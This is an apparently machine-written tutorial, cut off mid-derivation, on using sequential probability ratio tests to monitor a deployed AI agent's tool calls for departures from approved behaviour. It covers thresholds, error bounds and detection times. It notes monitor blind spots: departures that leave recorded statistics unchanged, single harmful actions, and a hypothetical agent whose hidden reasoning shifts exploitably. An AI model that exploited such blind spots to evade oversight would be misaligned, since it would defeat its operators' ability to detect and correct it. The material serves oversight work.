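# Sequential probability ratio tests for detecting when an AI agent's behaviour departs from a reference distribution

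## Watching a stream of behaviour for a departure

A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical method for choosing between two descriptions of a random process while the data are still arriving. It takes observations one at a time, adds up how much better each fits one description than the other, and stops as soon as the total is decisive. Abraham Wald developed it in 1943 for testing munitions, and medical researchers tried it in clinical trials from the 1950s. More recently, researchers have applied it and several methods derived from it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions through tools such as a file system, a database or an email account.

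Suppose a company has tested such an agent, approved the behaviour it observed and deployed it. Each step leaves a record. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) records a completed interaction as the prompt or context, the model's response, and whatever a user, a tool or the environment sent back. After each new record, someone has to conclude that the agent still behaves as approved, conclude that it does not, or wait for another record. One record is rarely enough to decide, because an agent whose behaviour has departed may still do the same things as before, but in different proportions.

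Suppose an agent acts only through tool calls, which are requests to run a program. In its approved behaviour, 2% of the calls go out over the network. After a departure, caused for example by a new model version or a malicious document the agent has read, 6% do. The approved 2%/98% split between network calls and other calls is the *reference distribution*, or baseline, written P0. The 6%/94% split is the *alternative*, P1, the departed behaviour that the operator designs the test to detect. What the agent actually does after a departure is its *true behaviour*, Q. In the simplest case Q equals P1, but the two may differ because the operator chooses P1 in advance. The example also assumes that the calls are independent of one another, which real tool calls seldom are.

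In fifty calls, the approved agent makes one network call on average and the departed agent makes three. The approved agent makes exactly two in about 19% of such batches and the departed agent in about 23%, so a person who sees two learns almost nothing about which agent made them.

### What one record is worth

The *likelihood* of a distribution is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Suppose the first three calls are two ordinary calls and then a network call. The likelihood of P0 is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0192, and the likelihood of P1 is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0530. The sequence is therefore 2.76 times as probable under P1 as under P0.

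Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so statisticians add their logarithms instead. The *log-likelihood ratio* of an observation x, measured in nats, is ln(P1(x)/P0(x)). It is positive when x fits the alternative better and negative when x fits the reference better. A network call scores ln(0.06/0.02) = +1.099, and any other call scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042, so about 26 other calls cancel one network call. The sum of the scores after n observations is S_n. For the three calls above, it is 1.015, the logarithm of 2.76. In an SPRT, the operator sets one threshold above zero and one below, continues while S_n lies between them, and decides when S_n crosses either. Wald's formulas relate the thresholds to the error rates the operator will accept.

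The test can make two errors. A *false alarm* occurs when the test declares a departure but there is none, and its probability is alpha. A *miss* occurs when the test accepts the reference but the agent has departed, and its probability is beta. (Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, and call the claim that P0 still holds the null hypothesis.) A false alarm stops a useful agent and wastes a reviewer's time, and frequent false alarms teach reviewers to ignore them. A miss allows a departed agent to keep working.

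The number of observations a sequential test needs is random. Statisticians call it a *stopping time* if the decision to stop at observation n depends only on the first n observations. A rule to stop at the third network call meets this condition, but a rule to stop at the last network call of the day does not, because nobody can tell that a call is the last one until the day is over. Xie describes an alarm on a language model as a stopping time, the first moment at which a detection statistic exceeds a limit set to control false alarms under the reference regime.

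### The average evidence in a call

How fast S_n moves depends on which behaviour is producing the calls. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the average evidence per observation against P0 when the true behaviour is Q and the operator knows Q:

D(Q||P0) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P0(x)),

where the sum runs over every kind of behaviour x in the record. It is zero when Q and P0 are identical and positive otherwise. If the agent has departed to P1,

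D(P1||P0) = 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.06592 − 0.03917 = 0.0267 nats.

Exchanging the two distributions gives the average evidence for the reference, and against the alternative, when the agent is behaving normally:

D(P0||P1) = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.06) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.94) = −0.02197 + 0.04084 = 0.0189 nats.

So on average S_n rises by 0.0267 per call under a departure and falls by 0.0189 per call under normal behaviour. Both figures average the same two log-likelihood ratios, with different weights. A network call carries far more information than any other call, and the departed agent makes three times as many. Only calls that don't use the network are evidence for the reference. Each one lowers S_n by 0.042, and under normal behaviour a network call raises it by 1.099 about once every fifty calls.

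The asymmetry is plainer if the approved agent never makes network calls. A single one would then prove a departure, and D(P1||P0) would be infinite. D(P0||P1) would be only ln(1/0.94) = 0.062 nats per call, because the departed agent also makes other kinds of call 94% of the time. The two directions are equal for some pairs, such as two coins with equal biases, one towards heads and the other towards tails. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) uses such a pair in a proof, which also relies on the fact that divergences add over independent observations. Because they add, two hundred calls from the departed agent in the original example carry about 5.3 nats on average.

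For agents that act in changing situations, *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) averages the divergence over those situations. It interprets this average as the long-run rate at which information accumulates, which is why detection time depends on it.

### Why an ordinary test does not survive repetition

The standard test of Wald's day, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed, fixes the number of observations, n, in advance. The operator collects all n observations, computes the likelihood ratio, and rejects the reference if the ratio reaches a constant k chosen to give the desired alpha. No other rule with the same n and alpha has a lower miss probability, as Coleman explains in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, drawing on Wald's own summary. In the network-call example, the ratio depends only on the number of network calls, so the operator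 only needs to count them. With n = 200, declaring a departure at eight or more network calls gives a false-alarm probability of 4.9% and a miss probability of 8.3%.

Those figures hold for a single test at call 200. An operator with a live agent will not want to wait that long, but running the same kind of test after every call and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate above the guaranteed level. Each extra test is another chance for an extreme count to occur by luck. A bad streak at call 40 can set off the alarm and end the test, even if the count would have evened out by call 200.

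In 1969, Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how often data with no real effect would give at least one significant result when tested at a nominal 5% level after each new observation. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) reproduces some of their results for normally distributed measurements and for yes/no outcomes that are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) checked the yes/no case with 10,000 simulated runs for each setting.

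| Observations, with a test after each | False alarms, normal data (Ludbrook) | False alarms, yes/no data (Ludbrook) | False alarms, yes/no data, simulated (Statistics in Seattle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The yes/no figures start lower because the first five looks cannot produce a false alarm. Even five heads in a row from a fair coin are not significant at 5% in a two-sided test. After that the false-alarm rate still climbs, and in the simulation it reached 26% by 150 observations. A stricter nominal level slows the climb but does not stop it. At 1%, the simulated rate after 150 observations was 6.6%.

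The same problem arises with tool calls. Suppose the operator tests after every call, at a one-sided 5% level, whether there have been too many network calls for a 2% rate. One network call in the first two calls is enough to raise an alarm, and the approved agent makes one there 4.0% of the time. The alarm needs two network calls in total from call 3 to call 18, and three from call 19 to call 41. The test has raised a false alarm on 7.8% of normal runs by call 18 and on 10.3% by call 41, which is still early in the agent's day.

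A well-tried way to control false alarms in clinical trials is to plan the number of looks at the data and make the threshold at each look stricter. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the total back to 5%. Unlike a trial, an agent may run for months with no set endpoint from which to plan the number of looks. If that number has no limit, the false-alarm probability of the unadjusted test tends to 100%.

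### The wartime question

Wald's test grew out of a complaint about wasted rounds in weapons testing. In 1942 a Statistical Research Group formed at Columbia University to work on military problems, with the economist and statistician W. Allen Wallis as its director of research. One problem was how to compare two projectile designs. In Milton Friedman's account, which Coleman quotes, the standard advice to the Navy was to fire a fixed number of paired rounds, say 1,000, and to prefer one design if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly inferior, or plainly better than anyone had hoped, and that the remaining rounds were pointless. His objection raised the question of whether a statistical rule could also determine when to stop early.

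Wallis discussed the idea with Friedman, who joined the group in 1943. They suspected that a test designed to stop early could outperform the best fixed-sample test, but thought the mathematics might be beyond them, so they took the idea to Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reprints Wallis's recollection of Wald's response. Wald was unenthusiastic at the meeting. He phoned the next day to concede that the idea made sense, but said he expected sequential tests to be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that such tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could tell them how to make them.

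Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the question. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, names Friedman and Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton, but not Wallis. Wallis was there and wrote down his version in 1950, so his account deserves some weight. The general idea was not new, and Harold Freeman's *Abraham Wald* (2008), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, mentions Walter Bartky in Chicago and George Barnard in England. Freeman credits Wald with the first general mathematical solution. The government kept Wald's September 1943 report classified until after the war. Wald's open publication was *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), in the June issue of the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*.

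### Different, worse, and harmful this once

Wald's two hypotheses are both about a distribution, so applying his test to an agent only helps determine whether its behaviour differs from the reference. People who run agents usually also want to know whether the behaviour has become worse and whether the current action is harmful, and they can easily mistake an alarm for an answer to all three questions.

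Suppose the share of network calls has tripled because the company moved its documentation to a website and the agent now looks things up there. The alarm is correct that the behaviour has departed from P0, but the change has done no harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues on these grounds that a warning system should ignore benign shifts and react to those that substantially raise a measure of loss, such as the error rate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a change in the model's errors, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for an excessive rise above the expected loss under P0. All three still test sequentially and control false alarms, but they test for harmful shifts rather than for any departure from P0.

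The opposite mismatch is more worrying. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them shift in a way that an adversary could exploit. A test on the approval rate cannot detect this shift. The paper proposes monitoring the agent's written reasoning as well, but acknowledges that stable written reasoning would not guarantee that the hidden reasoning is correct or unchanged. For any record of behaviour, if a departure leaves the probabilities of the recorded data unchanged, the KL divergence is zero and collecting more observations will not help detect it.

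A network call adds 1.099 to S_n whether it fetches a weather forecast or uploads the customer list. The test needs many calls to tell a 2% rate from a 6% rate, but one upload is enough to do the damage. A harmful course of action can also consist of steps that look fine one by one. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team, and starts by searching the customer database, a reasonable first step. *SafetyDrift* therefore tracks the risk that builds up over a task (what data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools have become, whether its actions can be undone) and tries to predict a violation a few steps ahead. This requires a model of how harm comes about, whereas an SPRT requires only P0 and P1.

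The operator can help the test detect worse behaviour, rather than just different behaviour, by choosing what to record. If each record is a reviewer's verdict on whether the action was acceptable, a rise in bad verdicts from 2% to 6% means the behaviour has got worse by the reviewer's standard, and the arithmetic is the same as for network calls. Xie similarly proposes monitoring scores for calibration, safety or agreement with outside feedback. But somebody has to supply the verdicts promptly and for enough of the actions, whereas a log of tool calls takes almost no work to collect.

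## How Wald's test reaches a decision

The operator starts an SPRT at S_0 = 0 and adds the log-likelihood ratio of each tool call until S_n reaches one of Wald's two thresholds:

upper threshold = ln((1 − beta)/alpha)

lower threshold = ln(beta/(1 − alpha))

At the upper threshold the test declares a departure, and at the lower one it accepts the reference.

Suppose the operator will tolerate a false-alarm probability of 1% and a miss probability of 5%. The upper threshold is then ln(0.95/0.01) = +4.55, and the lower is ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. Each network call adds 1.099 to the sum, and any other call subtracts 0.0417. An alarm therefore takes at least five network calls, and five are enough only if they all come within the first 27 calls. Six are enough if they all come within the first 54. An agent that makes no network calls passes at call 72.

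The table follows an invented stream in which the agent makes network calls at the positions shown and ordinary calls everywhere else.

| Position of network call | Network calls so far | S_n just before | S_n just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 2 | −0.07 | 1.03 |
| 37 | 3 | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| 49 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.52 |
| 58 | 5 | 2.19 | 3.28 |
| 66 | 6 | 2.99 | 4.09 |
| 71 | 7 | 3.92 | 5.02 |

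The test declares a departure at call 71. It does so quickly because seven of the 71 calls are network calls, which is nearly 10%, well above the 6% expected of the departed agent. In a second invented stream, the agent makes only one network call, at call 33. At call 99 the sum is −2.9853, just above the lower threshold of −2.9857, and at call 100 the test accepts the reference.

Because there are only two kinds of call, the operator can run the same test by counting network calls. After n calls in total, the test raises the alarm if the count reaches 3.99 + 0.0365n and accepts the reference distribution if the count is no higher than −2.62 + 0.0365n. On a graph of network calls against total calls, these thresholds are parallel lines. Their slope, 3.65%, is the network-call rate at which S_n neither rises nor falls on average.

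### Where the thresholds come from

Take any sequence of calls that ends in an alarm. Its likelihood ratio, which is e to the power S_n, has reached some threshold B, so the sequence is at least B times as probable under P1 as under P0. Now add up the probabilities of all such sequences. Under P1 the total is the probability of a correct alarm, 1 − beta. Under P0 it is the probability of a false alarm, alpha. Therefore

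1 − beta ≥ B × alpha, so B ≤ (1 − beta)/alpha.

A sequence that ends in acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at most some lower threshold A. These sequences have a total probability of beta under P1 and 1 − alpha under P0, which gives

beta ≤ A × (1 − alpha), so A ≥ beta/(1 − alpha).

The argument assumes that the test always ends. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove this by showing that the probability of reaching no decision within n observations shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

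Wald replaced both inequalities with equalities and took logarithms to get the thresholds above. These depend only on the error probabilities, not on the 2% or the 6%. P0 and P1 affect how fast the sum moves towards a threshold. The thresholds move further from zero as the operator demands lower error probabilities, but they do so slowly. Cutting alpha from 1% to 0.1% raises the upper threshold from 4.55 to 6.86, the equivalent of about two more network calls.

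The equalities hold exactly only if the likelihood ratio lands on a threshold when the test stops. This can happen in special cases, such as when P0 gives heads a probability of one third and P1 gives it two thirds. Every toss then either doubles or halves the ratio, and the operator can set the thresholds at powers of two. Network calls don't change the ratio in such regular steps, so it can overshoot a threshold. In the first invented stream, S_n jumped from 3.92 to 5.02, an overshoot of 0.47. The sequence was 152 times as probable under P1 as under P0, when 95 times would have been enough to stop the test.

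An alarm therefore usually rests on more evidence than the operator required, and false alarms are rarer than planned. An exercise in the MIT notes gives a lower limit on the actual false-alarm probability. If no observation can multiply the likelihood ratio by more than K, the limit is (1 − actual miss probability)/(K × B). Here K is 3 and B is 95, so the limit is 0.33%. Tracking the probability of every possible count from call to call gives an actual false-alarm probability of about 0.7%, compared with the 1% that the operator allowed. Overshooting the lower threshold has little effect, because an ordinary call can carry the sum past it by at most 0.042. The actual miss probability is between 4.8% and 5.1%.

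That last range includes values slightly above the 5% target. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's approximate thresholds guarantee an actual false-alarm probability of at most alpha/(1 − beta) and a miss probability of at most beta/(1 − alpha), with their sum at most alpha + beta. So one of them may exceed its target, but not both. With an alpha of 1% and a beta of 5%, the limits are 1.05% and 5.05%, and the excess hardly matters. With an alpha of 5% and a beta of 20%, the false-alarm probability could reach 6.25%.

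An operator can keep the false-alarm rate at or below alpha and the miss rate at or below beta by using likelihood-ratio thresholds of 1/alpha and beta. In the example, this changes the log thresholds only slightly, from 4.55 to 4.61 for the upper and from −2.99 to −3.00 for the lower. Fischer and Ramdas call this test the conservative SPRT. They note that two R packages for sequential testing use the approximate thresholds instead.

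### The fewest observations on average

Wald's first argument for the efficiency of his test ignored overshoot, as *Testing randomness* (2019) recounts. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz gave the full proof in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). They assumed that the observations are independent and come either all from P0 or all from P1. They proved that, under both P0 and P1, an SPRT's expected sample size is no larger than that of any other test whose false-alarm and miss probabilities are both no larger than the SPRT's and whose expected sample sizes exist.

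By the theorem, no test with equal or lower error probabilities can find departures sooner, even if it takes longer to clear a normal agent. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* puts the saving over a fixed-sample test at 50% or more of the observations in many cases. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) derives bounds on this saving for Brownian motion, a continuous random path that cannot overshoot the test's thresholds.

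Most proofs of the test's optimality assign a small penalty to each observed call, a much larger penalty to each wrong decision, and a prior probability to each hypothesis. The penalties for past calls are the same whatever happens next, and the likelihood ratio contains everything those calls reveal about which hypothesis is true. Whether to observe another call therefore depends only on the current ratio. Another call is worthwhile while the ratio is in some middle range, where new evidence could still change the decision. The best rule is to continue while the ratio is in that range and stop once it leaves, which is an SPRT.

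Making the argument rigorous took advanced mathematics, including continuity arguments and a mapping theorem from complex analysis. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, review proofs of this kind and give an elementary one for a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. They draw a grid with one cell for each possible count of heads and tails, and colour each cell according to whether the rule stops there and what it decides. Starting from any rule, they recolour cells in small steps until the rule becomes "stop when heads and tails differ by c". No step raises the combined penalty for errors and tosses, except an early one whose increase they can make as small as they like. The 1948 theorem covers the tool-call example, but this proof does not, because the example's rates of 2% and 6% are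 not symmetric about 1/2.

The theorem compares tests by their actual error probabilities, so an operator who uses Wald's approximate thresholds gets the best test for the error probabilities that result, which are about 0.7% and 5% in the example. A test that used the full 1% allowance for false alarms could detect departures sooner. People still use the approximations because the error probabilities of a given pair of thresholds are often hard to calculate, and finding the thresholds that give exactly 1% and 5% is harder still.

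### When the true rate lies in between

The theorem applies only when the agent's behaviour follows P0 or P1. If the agent's network-call rate is instead 3.65%, S_n has no drift and fluctuates until it crosses one of the thresholds by chance.

This can take a long time if the operator sets strict error probabilities. With alpha and beta both 0.001, the thresholds are +6.91 and −6.91. The expected length of a walk without drift is roughly the product of the distances from its start to the two thresholds, divided by the variance of one step. Here that is 47.7/0.0458, or about 1,040 calls, and overshoot would lengthen it. A fixed-sample test with the same error probabilities needs about 850 calls by the normal approximation, whatever the true rate. The SPRT is therefore slower on average at this rate, and about half of its runs end in an alarm.

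With the running example's looser error probabilities of 1% and 5%, the SPRT needs fewer calls even in this case, about 300 compared with 320 for the fixed-sample test. Stricter error probabilities reverse the advantage because the driftless walk takes time proportional to the square of the threshold, whereas the fixed sample size grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

How much this matters depends on why the operator chose 6%. If rates between 2% and 6% are of no concern, it matters little which way the test decides about them, and the only drawback is a longer wait. If the operator cares about an intermediate rate such as 4%, then 6% is too high a rate for P1. The error guarantees hold outside this range, because an agent with a rate below 2% is no more likely to cause a false alarm than one at exactly 2%, and an agent above 6% is no more likely to escape detection than one at exactly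 6%.

Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test minimises the longest expected duration over all possible rates. Gary Lorden's answer, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, uses a third rate between 2% and 6%. The operator runs one test of the third rate against 2% and another of the third rate against 6%. Each test can only reject the hypothesis it is run against, and the first to finish decides the result. If the test against 2% finishes first, the operator rejects 2% and declares a departure. With a suitable third rate, the procedure's longest expected duration approaches the shortest achievable as the error probabilities shrink. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) treats a modified problem, minimising the expected duration at one chosen rate other than the two hypothesised rates.

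Even when the true rate is exactly 2% or 6%, the theorem applies only to the average number of calls. A single run can last far longer than the fixed-sample test, and an SPRT has no upper limit on the number of calls it may need. An operator with a deadline can set a maximum number of calls and a rule for what to decide if the test reaches that maximum without a decision. This changes the error probabilities, but the operator can calculate them exactly if the data are simple and the maximum is modest.

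### Alarms without acceptance

Accepting the reference makes sense when an operator wants a verdict, for example on whether an updated agent behaves like the old one. It makes less sense for an agent at work, which may behave normally at first and depart from the reference later. The one-sided version of the test has no lower threshold, so it runs indefinitely unless the likelihood ratio reaches 1/alpha and triggers an alarm. With alpha at 1%, the alarm comes at a ratio of 100, or S_n = 4.61, and the first invented stream still triggers it at call 71.

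A test that never accepts the null hypothesis gives a normal agent unlimited chances to cause a false alarm. Unlike the repeated significance test, the one-sided SPRT still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below alpha over an infinite run.

Write M_n for the likelihood ratio after n calls, with M_0 = 1. A network call multiplies M_n by 3, and any other call multiplies it by 0.94/0.98. When the agent is behaving normally, the average multiplier is

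0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1.

The same cancellation happens for any P0 and P1 that allow the same kinds of call. The average of P1(x)/P0(x) under P0 is the sum of the P1 probabilities, which is 1. So under the reference, the expected next value of M_n equals its present value. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a *test martingale*. It behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt.

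Now suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 1/alpha. Stopping does not change the average, because each round either leaves the capital alone or multiplies it by a factor that averages 1. After any number of rounds n, the expected capital is still 1. Let p be the probability that the gambler has reached 1/alpha by then. Those outcomes alone contribute at least p × (1/alpha) to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. Hence

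1 ≥ p × (1/alpha), so p ≤ alpha.

This holds for every n, so the probability that M_n *ever* reaches 1/alpha is also at most alpha. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For example, a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one dollar into a hundred.

The proof requires P0 to be correct, but almost any P1 will do as long as its probabilities add up to 1. A poorly chosen P1 can delay or prevent detection, but it doesn't raise the false alarm rate above alpha. An error in P0 is more serious because it can. Suppose 3% of the agent's actions under approved behaviour are network calls, but the operator has recorded 2%. The average multiplier is then 0.03 × 3 + 0.97 × (0.94/0.98) = 1.02. Because this is above 1, the probability of an eventual alarm is no longer capped at 1% and rises to between 14% and 20%. If the operator instead regards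 3% as a departure, the test will miss it at least 80% of the time, because the sum rises on average only when the rate of network calls is above 3.65%.

At 6%, the sum climbs steadily and the test eventually raises an alarm with probability one, so statisticians call it a test of power one. Fischer and Ramdas quote an earlier result that the one-sided SPRT has the shortest expected time to an alarm under P1 among all tests with no larger probability of ever raising a false alarm. This result assumes the departure was present from the first call. After a thousand normal calls, S_n has typically fallen to about −19, and a new departure would first have to reverse that fall. Methods for detecting changes that begin partway through therefore reset the sum.

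### Recovering what overshoot wastes

Ville's inequality is also loose. A gambler who stops with 152 dollars instead of 100 accounts for more of the average wealth than the proof assumes, so fewer gamblers can reach the target than the inequality allows. Fischer and Ramdas found a way to use this looseness to raise alarms earlier.

If the next observation would take M_n above 1/alpha, the boosted test sets M_n to exactly 1/alpha. This cap doesn't change when the test stops, but it reduces the largest multipliers, so the average multiplier under P0 falls below 1. The test therefore multiplies the next likelihood ratio by a boosting factor of at least 1, as large as possible while the average, after the cap, stays at or below 1. The boosted process still satisfies the condition for Ville's inequality, so its false-alarm probability is at most alpha, and it never raises an alarm later than the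 original.

In the tool-call example, the boost begins when M_n passes 33.3, because one network call would then take it over the alarm threshold of 100. The boosting factor from that point is (1 − 2/M_n)/0.94. At M_n = 50 the factor is 1.021, so an ordinary call lowers the sum by 0.021 instead of 0.042. In the first invented stream, the boost affects only calls 67 to 70, and the alarm still comes at call 71.

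Fischer and Ramdas measured the savings on simulated normal data, where the departure shifts the mean by a set number of standard deviations. For the one-sided test, they averaged over 10,000 runs at each shift size.

| Size of the shift | Alpha | Observations saved by boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 5% | 3.4–11.8% |
| Known in advance | 1% | 2.3–8.4% |
| Estimated from earlier observations | 5% | 6.3–13.9% |

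When the shift was known in advance, the saving grew with its size, because a large shift makes each observation more informative, so the sum moves in bigger jumps and overshoots further. A subtle departure in an agent's behaviour would tend to fall at the lower end of these ranges, where boosting saves a few observations in a hundred. The saving was also small when Fischer and Ramdas tested for a share of 55% against 50% in yes/no data drawn without replacement from a finite population, because each answer moves the evidence only slightly. Network calls are rarer and move the evidence much more, so that result may understate what boosting would save in the tool-call example.

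To let the test also accept the reference, Fischer and Ramdas run a second test with the likelihood ratio inverted, and accept the reference when this second test rejects P1. They boost both tests. This version keeps both error probabilities within their targets and never takes longer than the conservative SPRT. It also needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate thresholds in every simulation they ran, but they have no proof that it always will.

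An older correction by David Siegmund estimates the overshoot and moves the thresholds inwards to compensate. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, each threshold moves by 0.583 times the shift in the mean. In the comparison by Fischer and Ramdas, Siegmund's thresholds needed fewer observations than boosting. The difference was barely visible in the one-sided test but could be substantial in the two-sided one. His formula is exact only in the limit of very small error probabilities, and in their simulations the miss probability seemed slightly above its target. The method also needs a new calculation for each kind of data, and it does not work when P1 changes as observations arrive. Fischer and Ramdas recommend it where it is reliable and offer boosting for other cases.

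Overshoot is one reason a test's actual error rates fall below the rates its designer guarantees, and this difference can mean that the test uses many more observations than it needs. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, divides the gap between the number of observations sequential procedures use and the theoretical minimum into separate terms, and computes them on published data. For Wald's test, the largest term usually came from using the guaranteed error rates instead of the achieved ones. A bound based on the achieved rates was much closer to the measured number of observations.

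An operator may need none of these corrections if each record shows only whether a call was a network call. A short program can compute the probability of every possible count, as in the calculation that gave 0.7%, and try lower thresholds until the false-alarm probability is as close to 1% as the discrete counts allow. Boosting is more useful when each record has many possible values, or when the operator revises P1 as the calls come in and cannot calculate the error probabilities beforehand.

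## Why detection time depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Once the operator has set the thresholds, the wait for an alarm depends on how fast S_n climbs. With alpha at 1%, the one-sided test raises the alarm when S_n reaches 4.61. The departed agent adds 0.0267 nats per call on average, which suggests a wait of 4.61/0.0267, or about 172 calls. This estimate is nearly right, although one might expect the scores collected by the time of the alarm to average more than 0.0267. The calls themselves determine when the test stops, and an alarm always comes straight after a network call, which makes the sum jump.

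### Wald's identity

Wald showed that no correction is needed. Let T be the number of calls after which a test stops, and let m be the average score of a single call. Writing E for an expected value,

E(S_T) = m × E(T).

Call n adds its score to the sum only if the test is still running when the call arrives, which depends only on the first n − 1 calls. Call n is independent of those calls, so its score averages m however they turned out, and its expected contribution to the sum is m × P(T ≥ n). Over all n, the probabilities P(T ≥ n) add up to E(T), which is why the expected sum is m × E(T).

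The identity fails for a rule that depends on future calls. Suppose the test stops just before the departed agent's first network call. Every score collected is then −0.042, so the sum is never positive, even though the agent's scores average +0.0267. This rule isn't a stopping time, because following it requires knowing the next call. The identity also requires E(T) to be finite. A one-sided test on a normal agent has at least a 99% chance of never stopping, so its expected length is infinite and the identity doesn't apply.

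The identity holds for expected totals but not for average proportions. When the test raises its alarm, the expected number of network calls is exactly 6% of the expected number of calls. But the share of network calls in each run, averaged over runs, is between 7% and 8%, because quick alarms follow streaks with an unusually high share. In the first invented stream, seven of the 71 calls were network calls. An operator who estimates the new network-call rate from the calls up to the alarm will therefore overestimate it on average.

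### From the identity to a number of calls

At the alarm, S_T equals the threshold plus the overshoot. If the agent has departed to P1, the average score m is D(P1||P0), and the identity gives

E(T) = (ln(1/alpha) + average overshoot) / D(P1||P0).

The overshoot is between 0 and C, the largest score a single call can have, so the expected wait is between ln(1/alpha)/D(P1||P0) and (ln(1/alpha) + C)/D(P1||P0). In the example C is 1.099, so the limits are 172 and 213 calls. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026) use the same argument in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* to bound the length of a test on data with two possible outcomes. Renewal theory, which studies how sums of random steps pass a level, gives an average overshoot of about 0.40 nats in the example, so the expected wait is about 187 calls.

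The expected wait depends on the false-alarm probability alpha only through its logarithm, so each tenfold cut in alpha adds 2.303/0.0267, or about 86 calls. The formula divides by the divergence, so a record with twice as much information per call roughly halves the wait.

The two-sided test, with an alpha of 1% and a beta of 5%, works the same way except that S_T can end near either threshold. If the agent's behaviour has departed from the reference, S_T ends near 4.55 with probability 95% and near −2.99 with probability 5%. Its average is 4.18, and dividing by 0.0267 gives 156 calls. For a normal agent the probabilities are 1% and 99%, the average is −2.91, and dividing by −0.0189 gives 154 calls. Overshoot adds about 14 calls to the 156 and two to the 154, so the sequential test still needs about half of the fixed-sample test's 320 calls.

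The limit based on C is useful only when the scores have a maximum. Suppose instead that each record is the length of a response, that lengths follow a normal distribution, and that the departure raises their mean by half a standard deviation. Very long responses can then have arbitrarily high scores. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes a bound that Gary Lorden proved for such cases in 1970. If Z is the score of one observation and Z⁺ is Z when positive and zero otherwise, the average overshoot is at most E[(Z⁺)²]/E[Z], whatever the threshold. For the response lengths, this bound is 1.47 nats. The divergence is 0.125 nats, so the expected wait at an alpha of 1% is between 37 and 49 responses. Siegmund's correction gives an estimate of about 39.

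For network calls, Lorden's bound is 2.71 nats, well above the simple limit of 1.10. Its numerator is large because a rare call has a high score, and its denominator is small because the sum climbs slowly. The bound is also loose for small shifts in the mean of normally distributed data. As the shift shrinks, the bound tends to 1 nat while the true average overshoot tends to zero. *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families* (2026) presents bounds intended to be tighter when the average increment is small. They hold at every threshold and cover higher moments of the overshoot, which describe its spread.

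### Which divergence sets which time

The first distribution in a KL divergence is the one that produces the data. D(P1||P0) therefore determines how long the test takes to detect a departed agent, provided that the agent behaves as P1 describes, and D(P0||P1) determines how long it takes to clear a normal one. In the example, these times are close, at 156 and 154 calls, but only by coincidence. The sum rises faster under a departure than it falls under normal behaviour, but the upper threshold is further from zero than the lower one because the operator asked for a lower false-alarm probability than miss probability. With both error probabilities at 1%, the thresholds are equally far from zero, and the test takes on average 168 calls to detect a departure and 239 to clear a normal agent.

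The asymmetry of the divergence matters when a departure makes a behaviour rarer. Suppose an approved agent asks its user for confirmation before 6% of its actions, and after a departure it asks before only 2%. This swaps the two distributions from the case where a rate rises from 2% to 6%, and the divergence that sets the detection time becomes 0.0189. At an alpha of 1%, the one-sided test needs about 244 actions to detect the fall, compared with about 172 for the rise. The fall takes longer to detect because a missing request is weak evidence of a departure, since the approved agent doesn't ask before 94% of its actions.

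### Why small departures take so long

Suppose a departure raises the probability of a network call from p to p + δ. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and positive on either side, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. Its second derivative at that point is 1/(p(1 − p)). The first term of the Taylor expansion that does not vanish is therefore the quadratic one:

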